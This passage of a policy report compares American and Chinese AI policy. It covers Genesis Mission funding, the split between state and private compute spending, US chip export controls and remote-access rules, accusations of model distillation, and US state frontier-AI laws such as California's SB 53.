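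By November, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission and companies had committed $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The companies' share consists of computing time, model access, tokens and similar contributions, so its value depends on how they price their own products. The agencies' share may include some research they would have funded anyway, because the order directed them to align existing AI programmes with the mission.

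The order provided no money. Most of its larger tasks are "subject to available appropriations", meaning Congress has to fund them. The White House requested $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget year, and both chambers rejected the request. A Senate committee's draft would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. In late November, Congress had not passed a 2027 budget for the mission, and the department was operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

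Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, told FedScoop that it was "limited by funding". He has also disputed reports that his office is diverting money from other research to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

### Shared computers, federal land and Stargate

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the shared-computing pilot from Biden's order, has run since January 2024 and has a more modest aim. Researchers and teachers compete for its resources, some of them contributed by companies. Jernite and colleagues contrast this with Genesis, which gives access to federal scientific data through agreements with selected partners. The Genesis consortium has since grown from about 40 members in July to about 70 in November, according to Gil.

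The federal government also owns land near power lines and nuclear sites, which is valuable to data-centre developers. In his infrastructure order of January 2025, Biden had already told the energy and defence departments to find sites to lease. In July 2025 the Trump administration chose four Energy Department sites, at Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Private developers are to finance, build and run the data centres there, so the government's main role is to provide the land.

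Stargate, which Trump announced at the White House on 21 January 2025, is a private venture of OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX. The four partners said they intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. SoftBank took responsibility for the financing and OpenAI for operations. Trump offered political support and help with electricity supply, but the announcement included no federal funding.

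### From "Eastern Data, Western Computing" to a national network

China was earlier to decide where data centres should go. In February 2022 it launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a programme that uses data centres in the west, where land and energy are cheaper, to process data from the crowded eastern provinces. China set up eight computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters in 14 provinces, regions and cities. According to Jernite and colleagues, the government steers developers to preferred locations partly by shortening administrative reviews there.

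Lower electricity prices explain much of Inner Mongolia's appeal as a place for data centres. A manager at state-owned China Mobile said that computing centres there pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, against 0.76 to 0.80 yuan around Beijing and Shanghai (Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*). A 100-megawatt data centre running all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about 289 million yuan in Inner Mongolia and about 683 million at 0.78 yuan, the midpoint of the Beijing and Shanghai range. The difference is nearly 400 million yuan ($58 million).

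The drawback is that distance adds delay. A signal in optical fibre takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres, which hardly matters when training a model but can matter for a robot or a driverless car.

In April 2026 China made a national computing network one of its "Six Networks", alongside water, power, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) describes the programme as the first to combine China's biggest infrastructure projects. The computing network is meant to link scattered data centres so that a customer in one province can easily use spare machines in another. By late September China had built more than 70 high-capacity routes between computing hubs and major users and approved 17 regional connection points, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026).

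宜 reports that China's industry ministry wants AI computing capacity to rise from 1,590 exaflops in 2025 to 9,800 in 2030. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly what a thousand Nvidia H100 chips can do, so the 2030 target is equivalent to almost ten million H100s. Reaching the target would require average growth of about 44% a year. Capacity had reached 2,185 exaflops by June 2026, up 177% in a year, so China could meet the target even if growth slowed sharply.

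The NDRC, China's planning ministry, expects 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, mostly by enterprises (Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026)). ifeng's *4万亿元，算力网建设，迎来明确信号* (2026) attributes the estimate to unnamed institutions, so it is a forecast rather than a budget.

The other figure, 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years, comes from a plan that Bloomberg reported in June and the government has not confirmed. According to the summary in *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push* (Avcioglu, 2026), China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres, and most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds. Domestic suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology. The total excludes spending by private companies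 such as Alibaba and Tencent.

### Is China's capacity idle or just scattered?

Chinese leaders have publicly acknowledged problems with the expansion. On 16 October 2026 Xi Jinping visited a computing hub in Inner Mongolia and warned against disorderly growth and excessive competition (Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*). The NDRC had said in July that local authorities and companies should not all rush to build and that supply should match demand.

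At the end of 2025, China's national scheduling platform could assign work to only about 7% of the country's AI computing capacity, which is the best available measure of how fragmented that capacity is. The platform was monitoring 1,129 facilities and could assign work to 110,000 petaflops, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Total AI capacity was 1.59 million petaflops. Much of the other 93% may have been busy with its owners' work. The lack of a shared scheduling system is less of a handicap than having small, separate data centres. Amazon and Google do not share a scheduling system either, but each has enough machines in one place to train a frontier model.

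The evidence of idle computing capacity in China is only qualitative. Liu Yunjie, a network scientist, writes in the Party journal *Qiushi* (translated by Ginger River Review) that China needs to make better use of computing capacity in its western regions. Pan Helin, an adviser to the industry ministry, warns of duplicate investment and idle resources but also expects a shortage of Chinese-made AI servers by 2030. Idle capacity and a shortage can occur together if the idle machines are too old, too far away or too few to run the models that customers want.

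Liu thinks better networks, his own laboratory's speciality, could partly make up for weaker chips. He cites Chinese tests in which training a model across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98% as efficient as at one site. Results are much worse on ordinary networks, where he writes that transmission efficiency falls almost to zero if more than 1% of data packets are lost. A good result on a dedicated test line also doesn't show that hundreds of customers could share the network as efficiently.

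### State funds and AI for science in China

In January 2025, China's industry and finance ministries set up a National AI Industry Investment Fund with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) from state-owned enterprises. Jernite and colleagues report that the fund invests mainly in AI chips and computing infrastructure. Unlike an American research grant, an investment from the fund gives the state a share in the company and possibly some influence over it. Chan (2026) testified to a House committee that a $138 billion national venture fund covers several technologies, with robotics among its main targets.

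China's science ministry and its main research funding agency launched an "AI for Science" programme in March 2023, more than two years before Genesis. The programme supports the use of AI in fields such as drug development, genetics, crop breeding and new materials. The AI Plus opinions later added aims much like the Genesis order's for scientific models and data.

In August 2026 a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips began operating in Zhengzhou, as part of a network that connects China's supercomputers. State television described it as the first of its size built entirely with domestic technology and said it would mainly be used for combined scientific and AI computing. China has no single program like Genesis, which puts the laboratories, data and machines under one director.

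### Public money against private spending

In this comparison for 2026, state money means what government agencies commit to AI programmes, plus what state-controlled companies spend on computing. Private spending means capital expenditure (mainly buildings and equipment) by companies that the state does not control. It includes some spending unrelated to AI.

US state money here means the $5 billion that agencies have committed to Genesis. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were planning to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan*. The state's share of the combined total is about 0.7%. Adding federal cloud contracts, which Jernite and colleagues put at around $7 billion in 2022, would raise it to only 1.6%.

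China's private total has to be estimated from individual companies' figures. Tencent spent 52.8 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, according to CCTV's *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026). At that rate, it would spend about $31 billion in a year. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, or almost $18 billion a year. Together, the two companies would spend about $49 billion a year.

The total for Chinese state spending on computing depends on whether one counts current spending or the reported plan. China Mobile spent 15.6 billion yuan on its computing network in the first half of 2026. If the other two state telecoms companies each spent as much, and all three kept up that pace, they would spend about 94 billion yuan ($14 billion) a year. The reported plan of 2 trillion yuan, spread evenly over five years, would come to 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) a year.

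| 2026 | State money | Private spending | State share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | over $5 billion | about $725 billion | about 0.7% |
| China, at the telecoms companies' current rate | about $14 billion | about $49 billion | about 22% |
| China, if the reported plan went ahead | about $59 billion | about $49 billion | about 55% |

These are rough estimates. The Chinese private total leaves out ByteDance, Baidu and others, so the state's true share is probably lower than the table shows. Even so, the Chinese state pays for a much larger share of China's computing than the American government does of America's. Private companies in China currently seem to spend more than the state telecoms companies.

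China's total is also much smaller. Spread evenly, the NDRC's 4 trillion yuan comes to about $118 billion a year from all investors, roughly a sixth of what the four American companies planned for 2026 alone. The gap in existing computing capacity is narrower. In Global Times' *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026), Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering puts China's share of the world total at 21% and America's at 46%. His estimate counts machines bought over many years, while much of the American spending in 2026 will not produce working data centres until later.

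Statistics on private AI investment, which usually count the money investors put into young companies, understate the Chinese state's role. They leave out the telecoms companies' data centres, and they may record an investment as private when a state fund supplied part of the money. They also leave out subsidised loans. Since January 2026, AI companies that borrow from banks to renew equipment can get an annual interest subsidy of 1.5% of the loan. On a loan of 1 billion yuan, the subsidy costs the government about 15 million yuan a year but helps direct the full billion towards new equipment. Local subsidies would add to this support.

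Estimates can also be too high. A fund's announced size is often a multi-year target, and adding the fund to the spending of the companies it invests in counts the same money twice. American support can be hard to see as well. A 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, which helps data-centre owners but appears in no AI budget.

### Is Genesis a Manhattan Project?

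In the Genesis order, Trump calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The deadlines partly support the claim of urgency. The ambition is harder to judge because the Department of Energy aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, and scientists do not agree on how to measure either.

The comparison is poor in most other respects. The army ran the Manhattan Project in secret and with one goal, while Genesis covers at least 20 challenges, from fusion energy to biotechnology, and invites companies and universities to take part. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or roughly $35 billion today, an amount the four American technology companies planned to spend every two and a half weeks in 2026. Spread over about four years, it cost around $9 billion a year in today's money, almost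 20 times what the Senate committee's draft would allow for Genesis.

The order also never mentions artificial general intelligence. Researchers on the platform are meant to train specialised scientific models and use companies' existing frontier models, so Genesis mainly accelerates the adoption of AI in science. It could still speed up frontier development indirectly, since chip design is one of the challenges it is meant to address.

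Chan applies the same comparison to China's effort to make its own advanced chips. It fits somewhat better there because the aim is narrower and the government has made it a high priority, but many competing companies are involved and the work will take far longer than four years.

### Have the programmes become more alike?

The two governments' purposes have moved closer in science. China started its AI for Science programme in 2023, and the United States launched a broader one, Genesis, in 2025. Each government also wants to connect machines owned by different institutions so that researchers can use them through one system. But China's network is meant for the whole economy, and the NDRC presents it partly as a way to increase domestic demand, while Genesis serves research, energy and national security.

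The two countries still differ greatly in who pays. American technology companies have raised their spending so quickly that Genesis funding is very small by comparison, even on a generous count. China's 2 trillion yuan plan, if carried out, would widen the difference. One American policy narrows it. The government made a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel a condition for paying out the rest of a grant, an arrangement that Jernite and colleagues compare to China's state-owned enterprises.

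The two countries also differ in who controls the computers, for similar reasons. American companies own nearly all the computers that train frontier models, including any they build on federal land, and the Energy Department gets access to those models through agreements. In China, Alibaba and Tencent also run their own data centres, but state telecoms companies are building a second system alongside them. Reuters reported in 2025 that new data centres with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips, according to The Standard's *China prepares US$295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* (2026). Washington has set no comparable requirement for the data centres on federal land, although the AI Action Plan would keep adversaries' technology out of American AI infrastructure.

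## What do US export controls do to the race?

American companies design the best AI chips, and since October 2022 exporters have needed a US licence to send the most advanced ones to China. Nvidia, the largest designer, has its chips made in Taiwan. The United States also claims control over chips made abroad with American technology, so sending these advanced chips from Taiwan to Shanghai requires a licence too.

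### How a chip control works

BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, decides which chips to control mainly by a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. At 8 bits it does twice as many operations, so the TPP stays the same.

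The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it combined high performance with a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connection and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new upper category, according to Export Compliance Daily, covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a "performance density" of 5.92 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that BIS added this measure to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip.

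A lower category covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, so it narrowly missed the first test on TPP and the second on density. Yet it could move data to and from memory faster than the H100, which often matters more than arithmetic speed when running a finished model. The TPP figures in this table are calculated from the makers' specifications.

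| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 | about 5,000 | about 2,000 | No licence needed until the 2023 rule |
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,370 | 4,000 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

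Chips that need an export licence can still be sold to China if BIS grants one. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the exporter can show a good reason, but under case-by-case review it may well agree. The administration can therefore open or close the Chinese market by changing the review policy, without changing which chips need a licence.

### From the diffusion rule to the H200

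In December 2024, the Biden administration extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. In January 2025, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required export licences almost worldwide, with easy terms for close allies and limits on how many chips most other countries could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

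The Trump administration was stricter at first about China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip there, which stopped sales. The administration reversed that decision in July, and in August Trump said that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from the chips. By then Chinese officials were discouraging purchases. Nvidia sold only about $50 million in H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to VectorShift.

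On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. BIS put this into effect in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The more lenient review applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gives as examples the H200 and the MI325X, which is only just within the limits.

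The conditions include checks on the buyer and a cap on volume. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) puts the cap at 50% of what the seller ships to American customers for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before export. Shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). Chips made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States, where they incur a 25% import tariff. The US probably requires this detour because its Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports.

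### How many H200s reached China?

Very few Nvidia H200 chips reached China in the first half of 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. It began approving deliveries one by one in August, but each company had to keep most of its US-approved allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

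Nvidia's sales of licensed chips in China then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. Nvidia said its August forecast had assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips there. The chips it sold were from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the shipments had stopped, but did not give a reason (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

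Chips sold to Chinese buyers have not necessarily entered mainland China. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two unnamed people who put the stockpile in Hong Kong at about 600,000 H200s. One person said that several major Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. If "several" means five, those companies received about 50,000 chips in total, or roughly 2% of China's AI computing capacity in June 2026. The reported stockpile would equal more than a quarter of that capacity.

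The stockpile figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Revenue of $2.4 billion from 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 per chip. At an assumed price of $30,000, that revenue would represent 80,000 chips. The sources may have exaggerated, or Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the chips as sold. Nvidia's revenue figure is the stronger evidence, although it also covers other Hopper products.

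Chinese companies would clearly buy more chips if they could. By the end of October sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight Nvidia H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Prices rose after Washington relaxed its controls, so Beijing's limits and growing demand must account for much of the scarcity.

### Chips rented in other countries

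A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them. It can rent computing power from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia, send its data there and download the trained model. In 2023 BIS extended its controls to data centres abroad that belonged to companies headquartered in China, partly to stop them training AI models there, according to Mondaq. The rules were less settled for renting from a non-Chinese owner. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

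On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this route. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Even at full theoretical speed, 750 H100s would take more than four years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that triggered Biden's reporting duty. So a Chinese company can still rent enough chips for small experiments, but hardly enough to train a frontier model in one place.

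The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one. A customer might try to stay below it by renting from many unconnected sites, but that arrangement would be more useful for running models than for one large training run.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already in use abroad can fall under the rule if their data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the limit. Data centres that were already doing so when the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception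 for American-owned companies. Finally, it formally repeals most of the diffusion rule.

Suspected diversion of chips through Southeast Asia had increased pressure for such a rule. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

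The rule may be vulnerable in court. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. If BIS did not want the rule, it may not enforce it eagerly.

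### China's answers

Beijing has discouraged purchases of American chips since at least July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. In 2026 officials let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training but wanted them to prefer Chinese processors for running models. CNA reports that officials could approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. This policy lets laboratories use better chips for training, where they need them most, and steers the larger market for chips that run models for customers to Chinese suppliers.

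ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent still order some chips from Nvidia. They have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that complies with US export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

China's chipmakers have benefited from both governments' restrictions. Before 2022, Chinese internet companies had little reason to take a risk on Huawei's AI chips when they could buy Nvidia's. Now they have to plan for the possibility that Washington or Beijing could cut off their supply of Nvidia chips. Huawei tries to compensate for its weaker chips by connecting more of them, which takes more electricity and engineering work. Chinese alternatives still lack some of the capabilities of Nvidia's H200, and the export controls on memory and chipmaking tools make the gap harder to close.

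China has also restricted its own exports. A day after Washington published the December 2024 rules, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. In April 2025, mainly in response to Trump's tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals needed for powerful magnets and other products. In October 2025, ten days after the United States extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced much wider rules. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence even for some goods made abroad, if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the goods' value. China would have reviewed applications connected with advanced chips individually.

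These rules closely resembled the American claim over chips made in Taiwan, so the two governments' trade controls had become more alike, whether or not their AI policies had. Both sides suspended their autumn measures after Trump and Xi met at the end of October, but China kept its April licensing requirements. The wider trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

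After the remote-access rule, China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

### Controls on the models themselves

The diffusion rule would also have required a licence to export the parameters of the most capable closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The administration never enforced this part either, and the November rule removed it. But in June 2026 an export-control order from the Commerce Department led the American developer Anthropic to withdraw two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for some weeks. Trump's executive order of 2 June had not authorised compulsory clearance of new models, but export-control law gave his officials another way to hold one back. Without the diffusion rule's threshold, developers have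 less warning than chipmakers of what might require a licence.

Neither chip controls nor limits on exporting parameters stop distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The strong model runs on its owner's chips, so the developer copying it needs far less computing power of its own. Developers legitimately distill their own models, for instance to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model against its terms of use.

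OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models in early 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. US officials have made similar accusations, which China rejects. OpenAI and Anthropic are well placed to detect copying because they have the account records, but they also have a commercial interest in restricting Chinese competitors, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence.

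Even if Anthropic's numbers are right, distillation cannot explain everything these laboratories have achieved. If the average answer were 1,000 tokens long, 16 million answers would contain 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 17 trillion that a trillion-parameter model would have to train on to reach Biden's threshold. Distillation helps most late in training, when a modest number of good examples can teach a model to reason or use tools, so the laboratory still has to build a strong model first.

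### Time for safety, or a reason to hurry?

Supporters of chip controls, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argue that a larger American lead would give developers time to make their models safe. A company eight months ahead could spend three months on testing and still be five months ahead. If its rivals depend partly on distilling its models, the pause would slow them too, and the lead would shrink by less than three months.

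The argument depends on controls slowing Chinese developers, and there is good evidence that they do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo rather than money. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the remote-access rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. Chinese models also trailed American ones by six to eight months in CAISI's tests, but this is weaker evidence because American companies spend much more.

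US export controls probably delay Chinese developers less than the rules imply. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting they were trained on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow to be sold to China. If the finding is right, some developers got around the controls, but the patterns can't be used to tell whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented abroad.

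The argument also depends on someone using the extra time for safety, and the evidence for that is weak. No American rule requires a developer with a lead to use any of it for testing, and the Trump administration has presented the lead as something to extend. The best counterexample is the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A country several months ahead can accept a delay of some weeks and keep its lead, but there is no public evidence that officials reasoned this way.

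Critics reply that controls make both countries hurry. Huang argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors, and Kessler made a related case in the bureau's January 2026 announcement, saying H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Huang's company stood to gain billions from those sales. Still, China's later behaviour supports his claim about competitors, since Beijing kept out most of the H200s it could have had and gave the business to its own suppliers.

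The controls are only partly responsible for China's chip drive. Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later. The controls made the drive more urgent and, more importantly, brought Chinese chipmakers more customers. There is less evidence that they made Chinese laboratories rush their models, and Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that the government was not in a hurry.

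A temporary lead could tempt US companies to move fast before Chinese chips catch up. This is plausible but hard to separate from the effect of competition among those companies, which would have spent heavily anyway. Controls might also make it harder for the two governments to agree on safety. Yet three days after the November rule, Beijing called for more coordination on AI risks and did not mention chips in its account of the leaders' meeting.

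The evidence suggests that US export controls probably slow the training of Chinese models for some years, but also speed up the growth of a Chinese chip industry that will eventually make the controls less effective. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how American developers and officials use the extra time.

### Acceleration, caution or neither?

Chip controls require permission to obtain an input to AI, but not to train or release a model, so the need for a licence is not in itself a sign of caution. A Chinese laboratory without a US licence can still train and release whatever it likes on other chips, and an American laboratory has no new duty. If Washington banned every chip sale to China and abolished every rule for its own developers, it would be odd to call that a cautious AI policy.

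A control on a rival is not acceleration either, because it does not help American developers build better models, except perhaps by leaving them more chips to buy. It is meant to change the gap between the two countries, and it can do so even if neither government changes its policy toward its own developers. The same reasoning applies to China's limits on H200 imports. China's spending on domestic chips does count as acceleration, because it increases the computing power available to its own developers.

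The order that led Anthropic to withdraw its models relied on export-control law, but it was a cautionary measure because it held up an American company's release. It delayed a frontier model more than anything in Biden's 2023 order did.

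## Do US states and Chinese provinces slow AI down or speed it up?

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, but several American states have. None of these state laws lets an official hold back a model, which the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's in June 2026. The states also compete for data centres with large tax breaks. Chinese provinces and cities compete for AI companies and have written hardly any rules that would slow those companies down.

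### What the state frontier laws require

California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have needed a way to shut these models down and an outside audit every year, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a model's size and cost were poor guides to how dangerous it was.

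A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the ban on risky releases. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must:

- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases the model
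- send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also protects employees who report these risks. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, or 0.1% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run.

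The leading developers already published safety frameworks, so SB 53 required little new paperwork. Its bigger effect is that companies can now be fined for breaking their own published promises. The law also restored much of the reporting duty that Trump had revoked, with the same computing threshold, and made more of the information public. It covers internal use of AI as well, whereas China's Interim Measures apply only to services for the public.

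New York also softened its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to SB 53, and lawmakers dropped the ban. The remaining law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. In both states, a governor blocked or removed the one provision that could have kept a model off the market.

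Audit requirements, which SB 53 had left out, returned in 2026. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, and California also passed audit laws. An auditor can find that a company has ignored its framework, which a regulator reading the company's own reports might miss. But an annual audit mostly covers what a company has already done, and developers now release several models a year.

### Colorado, Texas and the tax breaks

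Colorado had gone furthest in regulating everyday uses of AI. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and users of systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home to take reasonable care against discrimination. The state postponed the act, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. According to Broadband Breakfast, the privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The US Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the original act, but no court had ruled. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure to replace the act, although Polis had already expressed doubts about it when he signed it two years earlier.

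Texas slowed AI in 2026 by pausing grid approvals for data centres. Data centres cannot run without electricity, so a long pause could delay AI development more than SB 53's reporting requirements. Texas paused approvals because of electricity supply, and the pause would delay a data centre for streaming films as long as one for training a frontier model.

Texas has exempted large data centres from its 6.25% sales tax since 2013, which saves a company $62.5 million on every $1 billion of servers. About three dozen states had a similar exemption in 2025. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, gave up $928 million through its exemption in the 2023 budget year, according to the legislature's auditors. These sums are far larger than any fine a developer is likely to pay under a state safety law.

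Voters may make the tax breaks harder to defend. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll that month said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Democrats, many of whom had campaigned on these subjects, gained six governorships and now hold 30.

### How Washington tried to override the states

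In spring 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's main tax and spending bill. Senators negotiated a five-year version at the last minute. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) cites an estimate by the advocacy group Public Citizen that the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 state laws, including bans on deepfakes and rules for self-driving cars. The compromise collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

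Republican leaders considered trying again that November through the annual defence bill, according to the Center for American Progress' *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption*. Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" the same month (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). When Congress did not provide one, he signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025.

The order created the Justice Department's task force, put some states' broadband money at risk and asked officials to draft a federal law. The draft was to leave alone state laws on child safety and most rules on data-centre infrastructure, so a measure like Texas's pause was not its main target. The resulting legislative framework of March 2026 was only a request to Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

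The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried a different legal theory, based on the federal law that forbids companies to deceive their customers. It argued that if a state law made a developer alter a model's truthful answers, obeying that law would mean deceiving customers, so the state law would have to give way. On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted to seek comments on a policy statement that applied this reasoning to laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement only gives an agency's interpretation of the law, so a court would still have to agree. The theory also has little bearing on SB 53, which requires companies to publish plans and report accidents but doesn't regulate what their models say.

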